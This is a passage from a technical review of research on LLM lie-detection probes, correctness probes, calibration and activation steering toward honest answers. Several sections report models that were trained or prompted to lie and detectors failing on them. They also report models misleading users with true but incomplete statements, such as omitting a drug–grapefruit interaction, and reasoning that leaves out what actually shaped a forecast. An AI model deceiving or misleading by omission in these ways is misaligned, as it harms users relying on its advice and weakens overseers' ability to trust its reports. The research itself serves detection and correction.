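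Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They had three open models, of 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions in 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They treated an answer as false if it contradicted what the same model said as an ordinary assistant. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same role prompt, so that a probe could not infer the label from the prompt.

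Von Klinski and colleagues then built test sets that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to choose between "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. A third gave the model's character a false private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, which the researchers trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, so the earlier failures came at least partly from the training data. But the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests, and the probe may still confuse truth with properties they didn't test.

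Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle and may be excellent, but he doesn't believe them, as his own investments would show. Similarly, training fits a probe to the labels, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that the model is 80% sure, even if the probe is well calibrated. Calibration measures how well the probe's scores fit the labels, and is only indirect evidence of the model's confidence.

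Researchers test whether a model uses a truth direction by changing its hidden states. Marks and Tegmark found evidence that it does, since adding a truth direction made the model label false statements as true. But a difference-of-means direction trained only to separate likely text from unlikely text had nearly as large an effect in the 13B model (0.70, compared with 0.85 for the truth direction), and they could not fully explain why. Ying and colleagues found small effects, some of them negative, which also shows that the most general direction need not be the one the model uses to answer.

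Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) reply most directly to the sceptics in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, where they test the four requirements. They report high accuracy in large models, reliable changes in behaviour from steering, and consistent directions across subjects after training on varied data, but only moderate coherence. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays. Levinstein and Herrmann would not rule this out. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot track truth, pointing out that humans track truth fairly well even though evolution selected them only for reproduction.

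The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Large models appear to represent whether simple statements are true and to make some use of that information, which is enough for belief on an undemanding account. But the evidence does not support treating any particular probe's output as the model's settled opinion, especially when the model is small or a user is pressuring it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also question the assumptions behind existing probes and replace the true-or-false classifier with one that has more than two classes. A two-way probe must label every statement true or false, even one the model has no basis for judging, such as the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

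Detecting dishonesty is even harder when training has made a model lie. *Did you lie*, a 2026 study, tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to lie and whose reasoning contained evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector based on hidden states or logprobs did much worse when the lying came from training.

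A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models do this reliably. For example, a model asked about taking simvastatin with grapefruit juice might reply that the juice is rich in vitamin C and that many people drink it with breakfast, without mentioning that it interacts with the drug. Both claims are true, so even a perfect truth probe would not flag them.

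## Correctness probes: predicting whether the model's own answer is right

A truth probe scores any statement, regardless of who wrote it. People using a model for advice more often want to know whether the model's own answer is right. The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is, but small open models tend to give nearly the same number every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked 524 trivia questions of seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100% after each answer. Six of the seven stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of trials, and two never went below 50% in more than 500 answers.

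Cacioli tested whether models' stated confidence carries usable information, using a method adapted from clinical personality tests, which screen out people who give the same response to everything. Stated confidence counts as invalid if, for example, more than 95% of the ratings fall on the same side of 50%. All seven models failed. Their AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, but only the few answers rated below the ceiling contributed to the ranking that AUROC measures. Replacing the percentages with ten verbal categories disrupted the answers themselves, and the accuracy of five models fell below 5%. The study used one short prompt for percentages and always took the most likely token, so a more elaborate prompt might produce more varied numbers.

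A probe on a small model's hidden states can predict whether its answer is right much better than the model's stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.554 for Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence and 0.701 for the entropy of its first-token distribution. A probe on a middle-layer hidden state at the answer's last token reached 0.837.

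Researchers train a truth probe on statements labeled true or false, and a correctness probe on the model's own answers, graded right or wrong. If a model sincerely gave the wrong opening year for an obscure railway station, a truth probe would accept the answer. A correctness probe could still give it a low score if the model had often been wrong about obscure stations in the training questions, even if the model did not have the right date. But a probe that works this way is predicting which questions are hard for the model, and may not help much in comparing different answers to the same question.

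### From a hidden state to a probability

To build a correctness probe, researchers ask the model a set of training questions and record one hidden state $h_i$ for each answer, always at the same layer and position. They grade each answer, with $y_i = 1$ for right and 0 for wrong. As with a truth probe, logistic regression then fits a weight for each number in the hidden state, here with a constant $b$ added, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

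$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise

$$L = -\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only about 10,000 training answers could memorise many of the labels. The constant $b$ has no penalty, so at the minimum the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ must be zero, which gives

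$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0$$

The probe's average score on its training answers equals the share of them that are right, so if the model got 73% right, the scores average 73%. Training on graded answers sets the probe's scale, which is one reason a probe usually has a low ECE on questions like its training questions, while a percentage stated by the model may not. The scale may not hold on questions where the model is right much more or much less often.

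*HARISSA* (2026) finds that probes on the hidden state at the end of the answer predict correctness better than probes at the end of the question, since the later state also reflects what the model wrote. As a control, the paper tests a classifier that uses only the text of the question. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.74 would therefore only match the control on BBH, but would be well above it on the medical questions.

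### One probe, four sets of questions

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B. Each model reasoned about a question, gave a short answer and stated a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe's input was the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. For Qwen3 14B, this was a vector of 5,120 numbers from layer 24 of 40. Xi and colleagues trained the probe on about 10,000 TriviaQA answers and chose its layer using TriviaQA alone. They tested it on 1,000 new questions from each of four question sets, with ten answers per question.

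| Questions (Qwen3 14B) | Answers right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-Open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

EntityQuestions asks for simple facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and SimpleQA has short questions chosen because they are hard for models. The most impressive result is on EntityQuestions, where the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 27% but the probe stayed as well calibrated as on TriviaQA, so the hidden states must have reflected the lower accuracy. Results for Ministral 3 8B were similar, though its probe had a higher ECE on SimpleQA.

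The probe's SimpleQA result is weaker than it looks in the table. Its Brier score was 0.076, far below the 0.532 for stated confidence, but the model gets only 6.6% of these questions right, and giving every answer a confidence of 6.6% would yield a better score of about 0.062. On EntityQuestions, using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer gives 0.196, while the probe gives 0.097, so there the probe adds a lot of information about individual answers.

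Labelled answers can also improve stated confidence without a probe. Xi and colleagues fitted a curve that mapped Qwen3 14B's stated percentages to its accuracy on TriviaQA, which reduced the ECE to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. So calibration is no reason to use hidden states on questions like the training questions. On the other three sets, however, the curve's average ECE was 0.274, compared with 0.062 for the probe in a parallel run. The curve also could not improve ranking, where the probe had a large lead on all four sets.

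A stricter comparison tested the probe against a logistic regression on four signals that need no hidden states: the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it, the stated confidence and the token probability. The regression had an AUROC of 0.858 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.697 elsewhere, compared with 0.948 and 0.795 for the probe. The hidden state therefore contained information about correctness that these signals did not.

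### Hard questions and wrong answers

An ordinary AUROC compares right and wrong answers across all questions, so a probe can score well just by detecting which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe gives every easy answer 90% and every hard answer 10%. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one scores higher in 81, they tie in 18, and the wrong one scores higher in 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

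When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, their probe's AUROC on Qwen3 14B fell to 0.650. Counting how often each answer appeared among the ten samples did about as well, at 0.637, and did slightly better than the probe on Ministral 3 8B. The probe was also poor at choosing among answers. With 32 samples for each TriviaQA question, choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions. On NQ-Open, the most common answer was right more often than the probe's choice.

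Probe results can differ during reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies probes on models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Before these models had committed to an answer, their hidden states added little to a baseline that already used each question's difficulty to predict correctness across questions. The hidden states could still distinguish between two answers to the same question.

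A probe that recognises hard questions can help a user decide which answers to have a person check, even if it cannot choose between answers. It helps much less with mistakes that the model makes every time. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3 14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU in four different orders, using a new probe for this format. When the model chose the same wrong option in all four orders, its stated confidence averaged 89% and the probe's score averaged 67%, though only about 4% of the answers in this group were right. The probe rated these errors lower than consistently right answers, which averaged 91%. This is in line with the partial signal that Tan and colleagues found for errors that semantic entropy misses, but a user who saw a score of 67% would be badly misled.

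Without retraining, the TriviaQA probe ranked Qwen3 14B's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.864 versus 0.638), but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398. The model got 94.4% of the scored answers right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.056 of that error, and the rest came from scores that were much too low. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045 because the model was almost always confident and almost always right. The probe would therefore have been more useful for finding the few wrong solutions, but a user who took its scores as literal probabilities would have rejected many correct ones.

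### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Using a probe requires access to the hidden states every time the model answers. Xi and colleagues avoided this by training the model to write the probe's scores itself. They sampled 20 answers to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions and scored them with the probe. A program then replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end of the answer and wherever the reasoning mentioned a confidence. In one example, the model was 85% confident that the first British city to be a European City of Culture was York, when it was actually Glasgow. The probe gave the answer 66%, so the training text kept York as the answer and changed both mentions of 85 to 66.

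Another language model filtered out examples whose wording didn't fit the new number, such as those that said "definitely" beside a confidence of 35%. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 14B on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They then compared its stated confidence with other scores on the three sets of questions not used in training.

| Confidence score (Qwen3 14B) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
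|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| The same, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Stated after training on probe scores | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Stated after training on one average probe score per question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| Stated after ConfTuner training | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| The probe itself | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

The probe's scores caused the improvement, since a model trained in the same way on the confidence it had originally stated had an ECE of 0.522. Averaged scores worked slightly better than individual ones, which is expected if the probe mainly recognises hard questions. Training on the share of the 20 samples that were right gave an ECE of 0.227, even though that share is a more accurate estimate of how often the model gets a question right. Xi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model can learn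 a pattern only if its own hidden states reflect it, and that it would have to memorise anything else in the share one question at a time.

ConfTuner, an earlier method, gets this improvement without a probe. It trains the final stated confidence directly with a version of the Brier score, and in Xi and colleagues' only run of it, it had the best AUROC of any stated confidence. But when a response also mentioned a confidence in its reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

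Cacioli had less success with Gemma 3 4B, training it to state what percentage of its ten sampled answers were right. The first attempt used only questions where the most common answer was correct, so nearly every training example said 95%, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Including the other questions raised the AUROC to 0.774, so a model evidently needs examples of low confidence to learn when to express it. But the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The answers it gave 5% were right 22% of the time, and the answers it gave 95% were right 77% of the time. This training also lowered its accuracy on trivia from 57% to 50%.

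All these methods need the weights only during training. Afterwards, the user sees the improved confidence estimates in ordinary text, so the developer of a closed model could also use these methods, and its customers would benefit without access to the internals.

### Forecasting the news

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on questions about future events instead of trivia. The model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B trained to predict the news. The researchers work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, and Eternis, which developed the forecaster. Each prompt contained a question and some news articles, and the model replied with a short answer and its probability.

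Their probe used the hidden states of many tokens at layer 21 instead of a single one. If the rows of $X$ are the hidden states of $N$ tokens, it computes

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

where $L$ and $R$ are small matrices learned in training. Each matrix compresses a hidden state to a few numbers. The formula multiplies every number from one compressed version by every number from the other and averages the products over the tokens, so it records which features tend to occur together. A weighted sum of the results gives the confidence. Probes that took a weighted average of the hidden states ranked forecasts about as well, but were persistently overconfident.

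On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probability. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. But the probe and the stated probability had practically the same AUROC, about 0.76, so the probe would be no better for choosing which forecasts to check. Since accuracy rises with the stated probability, a curve fitted to past forecasts could correct much of the overconfidence without using hidden states.

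The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from news sources that were absent from training. Its ECE was 0.064 on Sky Sports questions, against 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, against 0.178. However, the probe's ECE on Al Jazeera questions was higher than that of stated confidence on the original questions.

Replication on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, gave larger differences.

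| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Some of the reasoning in the GLM tests already included the answer or a probability, which could have helped the probes. After Sarfati and colleagues excluded those cases, the AUROC gain remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air, but for GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055 with a confidence interval that included zero.

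The forecasting probes could do well largely by detecting whether the model has found the answer in the articles it was given. Eternis-Forecaster got 86% to 94% of questions right when the articles mentioned the answer, but only about 26% to 33% when they did not. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Finding the answer in the articles is a sensible basis for confidence, but a probe that detects this may not help with questions that come without articles.

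Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time to see whether the written reasoning reflected the evidence behind a forecast. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary runs, but the probe's score still moved by an average of 6.5 percentage points. It moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time.

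The researchers overstate the result when they call the probe a lie detector, because reasoning that leaves out an influence is incomplete but doesn't necessarily state anything the model has information against. The probe also didn't reveal a hidden change, since the stated probability had moved as well. Each forecast was an average of only three runs, so random variation may have caused some of the changes in both numbers. The test does show that the written reasoning is a poor guide to which article mattered. When the researchers instead inserted a misleading article, the reasoning omitted its influence less often. The model adopted the false evidence without mentioning it in only 12 of 489 questions.

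### Why the studies disagree

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, probes and agreement among ten samples on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions covered facts and mathematics. Besides ECE, they used a standard way to split the Brier score into parts. If $\bar{y}$ is the share of all answers that are right, then approximately

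$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \bar{y})^2$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and higher is better. In the earlier example of 100 answers, Model B gave every answer 70% confidence, so its resolution is zero. Model C separated its answers into a group of 60 that was 95% right and a group of 40 that was 32.5% right, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.375², or about 0.094. Subtracting that from 0.21 gives its Brier score of 0.116.

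| Signal (842 questions) | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

These figures cover only the questions with all three signals. On the larger sets available for each signal, the ECEs were even closer, between 0.036 and 0.043. Stated confidence has only half the resolution of agreement among samples, despite its similar ECE, because most of its scores stayed close to the average accuracy, as Model B's did.

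In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting test, the probe had a much lower ECE than stated confidence but the same AUROC. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar ECE for both, but their probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of this difference comes from recalibration. Ghosh and colleagues used labelled answers to rescale every signal, separately for each model and set of questions, which removes most errors of scale. Sarfati and colleagues compared their probe with the raw stated confidence, without correcting its overconfidence. The models also differ. Eternis trained its forecaster to give useful probabilities, while the Qwen2.5 assistants stated confidence of 90% or more in 87% of their replies.

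In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, agreement among samples beat the probes. The probes were at a disadvantage because, like semantic entropy probes, they predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, and they used the hidden state from before the model had written anything. A probe trained on graded answers might have done better. The study also compared the probes with a simple classifier that used only which words a question contained. For 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the probe did no better than this classifier at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. Probes at later layers did beat the classifier, but the study had kept only combinations where at least one layer did.

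In an older paper, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues were more pessimistic about probes in general. They trained probes on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. With the model's own weights frozen, the probes beat other methods on multiple-choice MMLU questions but did poorly when the model had to write its own answer. The probes did better when training also adjusted the model through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network. With a thousand graded answers, this version outperformed the methods that needed no training.

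Xi and colleagues' frozen probes did much better, and three differences between the studies may explain why. Kapoor and colleagues took hidden states from the last layer, whereas Xi and colleagues used layers about 60% of the way through the model, because they found that probes near the output transferred worst to new questions. Xi and colleagues' models had also reasoned before the hidden state was probed, so it could reflect facts recalled during that reasoning. Finally, Xi and colleagues trained and tested on short factual questions, whereas MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. When they moved from facts to mathematics, their probe's scale failed too. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

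Kapoor and colleagues also found that a capable model can learn to predict whether another model's answers are right. A correctness probe therefore partly detects how plausible an answer looks to a well-informed reader, rather than knowledge that only the answering model has.

### What hidden states add to token probabilities

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) traced where in a model's hidden states its stated confidence comes from. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question and the model's answer, then a new line, and later a request for a confidence rating. A token can use information only from earlier tokens, so at the new line the model had no request for a rating to draw on.

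The model had nevertheless already assessed the answer by the new line that follows it. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at that new line in a high-confidence question with the one from a low-confidence question, the model's rating fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect. The researchers also prevented the last token before the rating from using certain earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the new line changed it in about 21%. The model apparently retrieves an assessment it made just after the answer, but the effects were partial, so information may also reach the rating in other ways.

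This assessment contains more information than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the new line explained 38%. But stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information in the hidden state may therefore affect stated confidence without having much to do with accuracy.

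Correctness probes mostly outperform token probabilities in direct comparisons. Apart from the Gemma 3 4B result, the clearest case is mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3 8B's answers to the MATH dataset and tested it on harder problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probability over the whole response, and an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative. They repeated the test on a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, using a method from Ma and colleagues that separates this goal from accuracy. The probe still had the highest AUROC, 0.929 against 0.865, but stated confidence had the lower ECE after rescaling, 0.125 against 0.143.

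Token probability requires no graded answers or choice of layer, so it makes sense to measure it first and keep a probe only if the probe ranks new answers better.

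## Steering a model toward honest answers

Steering alters a model's hidden states while it writes, to try to improve its answer, whereas a probe only reads them. If a model has learned that grapefruit juice and simvastatin are unsafe together but agrees with a user who thinks otherwise, steering might make it give the warning. A few hundred labelled examples are usually enough to find a direction to steer in, and adding that direction to the hidden states takes almost no extra computation.

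### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head adds its own contribution to the hidden state. Their main model, LLaMA 7B, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

Their examples came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as the belief that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat. Each question comes with several true and false answers, 5,918 in all. The method has four steps:

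1. Run each question and answer through the model, record every head's output at the last token, and train a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than guessing on held-back answers, while the best reached 83.3%.
2. Keep the most accurate heads (48 of the 1,024) and leave the others alone.
3. For each kept head, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\theta$. Also measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's outputs along that direction.
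4. During generation, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each kept head at every new token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

If $a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and the matrix $Q_l^h$ turns that output into a contribution to the hidden state $x_l$, the attention part of the layer becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h Q_l^h\left(a_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

Suppose a head's output had only two components, averaging (2, 1.5) for true answers and (0.5, −0.5) for false ones. The difference is (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so $\theta$ is (0.6, 0.8). With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $\alpha$ = 2, the method adds 2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). An output of (0.5, −0.5) becomes (1.1, 0.3), two-fifths of the way to the average for true answers. Li and colleagues chose a strength of 15, which moves each kept head's output 15 standard deviations along its direction,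 far outside its usual range.

### Adding one vector to a whole layer

Most later methods ignore the separate heads and add one vector $v$ to the whole hidden state at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector again usually comes from the difference between hidden states in contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question.

The terms that inference-time intervention adds don't depend on the question, so they also amount to a constant vector at each layer it changes. Li and colleagues point out that one can therefore store them permanently in the model's biases, which are constants that a layer adds anyway, and they published a Llama 2 model edited this way. Inference-time intervention builds its vector from the heads that best separate true answers from false ones, and it can spread the change over many layers. Whole-layer steering instead makes one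 larger change that affects everything the hidden state carries. When Li and colleagues steered all the heads instead of the best 48, truthfulness improved much less.

Adding a constant vector also shifts tokens that are already on the honest side. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests two selective alternatives. Suppose that along the steering direction, hidden states average 4 in honest answers and 0 in dishonest ones, and a classifier puts the boundary at 2. Adding the full difference moves a token at 1 to 5 and a token already at 5 to 9. One alternative moves the token at 1 to the honest average of 4 and leaves the token at 5 unchanged. The other reflects tokens below 2 across the boundary, so a token at 1 moves to 3 and a token at 1.9 moves only to 2.1.

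### TruthfulQA as a test of steering

On TruthfulQA, two fine-tuned language models judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. The main score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment", which counts as true.

| Model and method | True | True × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
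|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| With example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| With intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| With both | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| With intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| With intervention | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are early assistants built from LLaMA. The intervention doubled Alpaca's score, which did much to make the method known. But on LLaMA itself, putting truthful example answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention, and combining the two gained only two more points. The intervention hardly changed LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on which listed answer the model gives the highest probability. In that run, it changed what the model wrote much more than how the model ranked the options.

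Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative answers, a measure of helpfulness. It fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna and from 97% to 89% for LLaMA. Li and colleagues found that "I have no comment" became more common as they raised the steering strength, so some of the gain in truthfulness came from answering fewer questions.

Li and colleagues derived the steering directions from other questions in the same benchmark, so steering may make the model resist popular myths without making it more truthful in general. Human checks showed that the automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness. When the same directions were applied to other question sets, scores rose less, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. All three tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether free-text answers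 also improved.

Papers testing newer models still report gains. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to set the intervention. It raised Llama 3 8B's combined score by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of answers informative, which largely avoids the earlier loss of helpfulness. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports improvements on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but it had only 81 questions to divide between finding the direction and testing it. Even if nearly all of them were used for testing, a score near 50% would have a standard error of more than five percentage points.

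### Releasing information and supplying it

TruthfulQA mixes the aim of making a model say what its own information supports (honesty) with the aim of making more answers right, whatever caused the errors (accuracy). A model that repeats a myth may also have learned the correct account, which steering could then bring out. But a model that learned 1871 as the opening year of a small railway station, when that year is wrong, has no correct year to bring out. Adding one fixed vector to every answer can't supply the year either, because the vector can't contain the opening dates of thousands of stations.

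MASK, a more recent benchmark, measures honesty separately from accuracy, so a model with a false belief can still score as honest. It elicits the model's belief with a neutral question, then puts the model in a situation that rewards saying something else, and checks whether the two statements agree.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to test whether it helps to spread steering across layers. At each layer they computed the differences between hidden states for honest and dishonest prompts, and took the main direction along which those differences lay. They then added each layer's direction with a strength that follows a bell curve over depth:

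$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the layer where steering is strongest, and $\sigma$ is the width of the curve. If $\mu = 16$ and $\sigma = 4$, layer 12 gets 61% of the full strength and layer 8 gets 14%.

| Model | Honesty, no steering | One layer | Spread across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | – | 38.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
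| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |

Spreading the intervention across layers beat both alternatives on six of the seven models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The exception was Mistral, where steering a single layer was clearly better. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, spreading the intervention also beat random and uniform spreads of the same total strength, as well as light fine-tuning on the same contrast between honest and dishonest behaviour.

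These gains are probably real but may be overstated, because Góral and colleagues tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported averages over the whole benchmark, including that quarter. Even with tuning, the single-layer method made two Qwen models less honest than they were without steering. The study didn't compare steering with a prompt asking for honesty, or test how steering affected the models' other abilities.

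Herbster and colleagues tested larger and newer models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, to tell the model about a mistake it had supposedly made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and to instruct it to deflect if the user asked. The prompt therefore contained all the information the model needed to answer honestly. With steering, Llama's honesty ratings reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 at the best layers, and the text stayed coherent.

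The same direction worked outside these scenarios. It raised honesty scores on MASK, reduced deception in the multiplayer game *Among Us*, and restored honesty in a model that had begun to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on narrow data. Adding a constant vector damaged general ability the most and made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. Reflecting only the tokens on the wrong side of the boundary did the least damage. This is the best evidence that steering can make a capable open model more honest, though another language model judged the main scenarios, and most of the dishonesty came from prompts that asked for it.

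### Wrong answers that steering did not fix

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct factual errors. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to each of seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They used a probe on the hidden states to find a direction separating right answers from wrong ones, then added that direction just before the first answer token at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answers became right in any model at any strength.

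Roy and colleagues tested a narrow kind of steering. They changed one position at one layer, whereas Li and colleagues changed 48 heads at every generated token. Steering at the last layer instead also corrected no answers. Five of the seven models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the smallest, GPT-2 Small, got 13% of the questions right. These models probably never contained many of the correct answers in a usable form.

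A correction rate of exactly zero is still surprising. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total, and a random disturbance strong enough to change many of those should have corrected a few by luck. Roy and colleagues also report zero when sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7, where chance alone should produce some corrections. Counting how many answers changed at all would show whether the intervention pushed the models in the wrong direction or hardly affected them.

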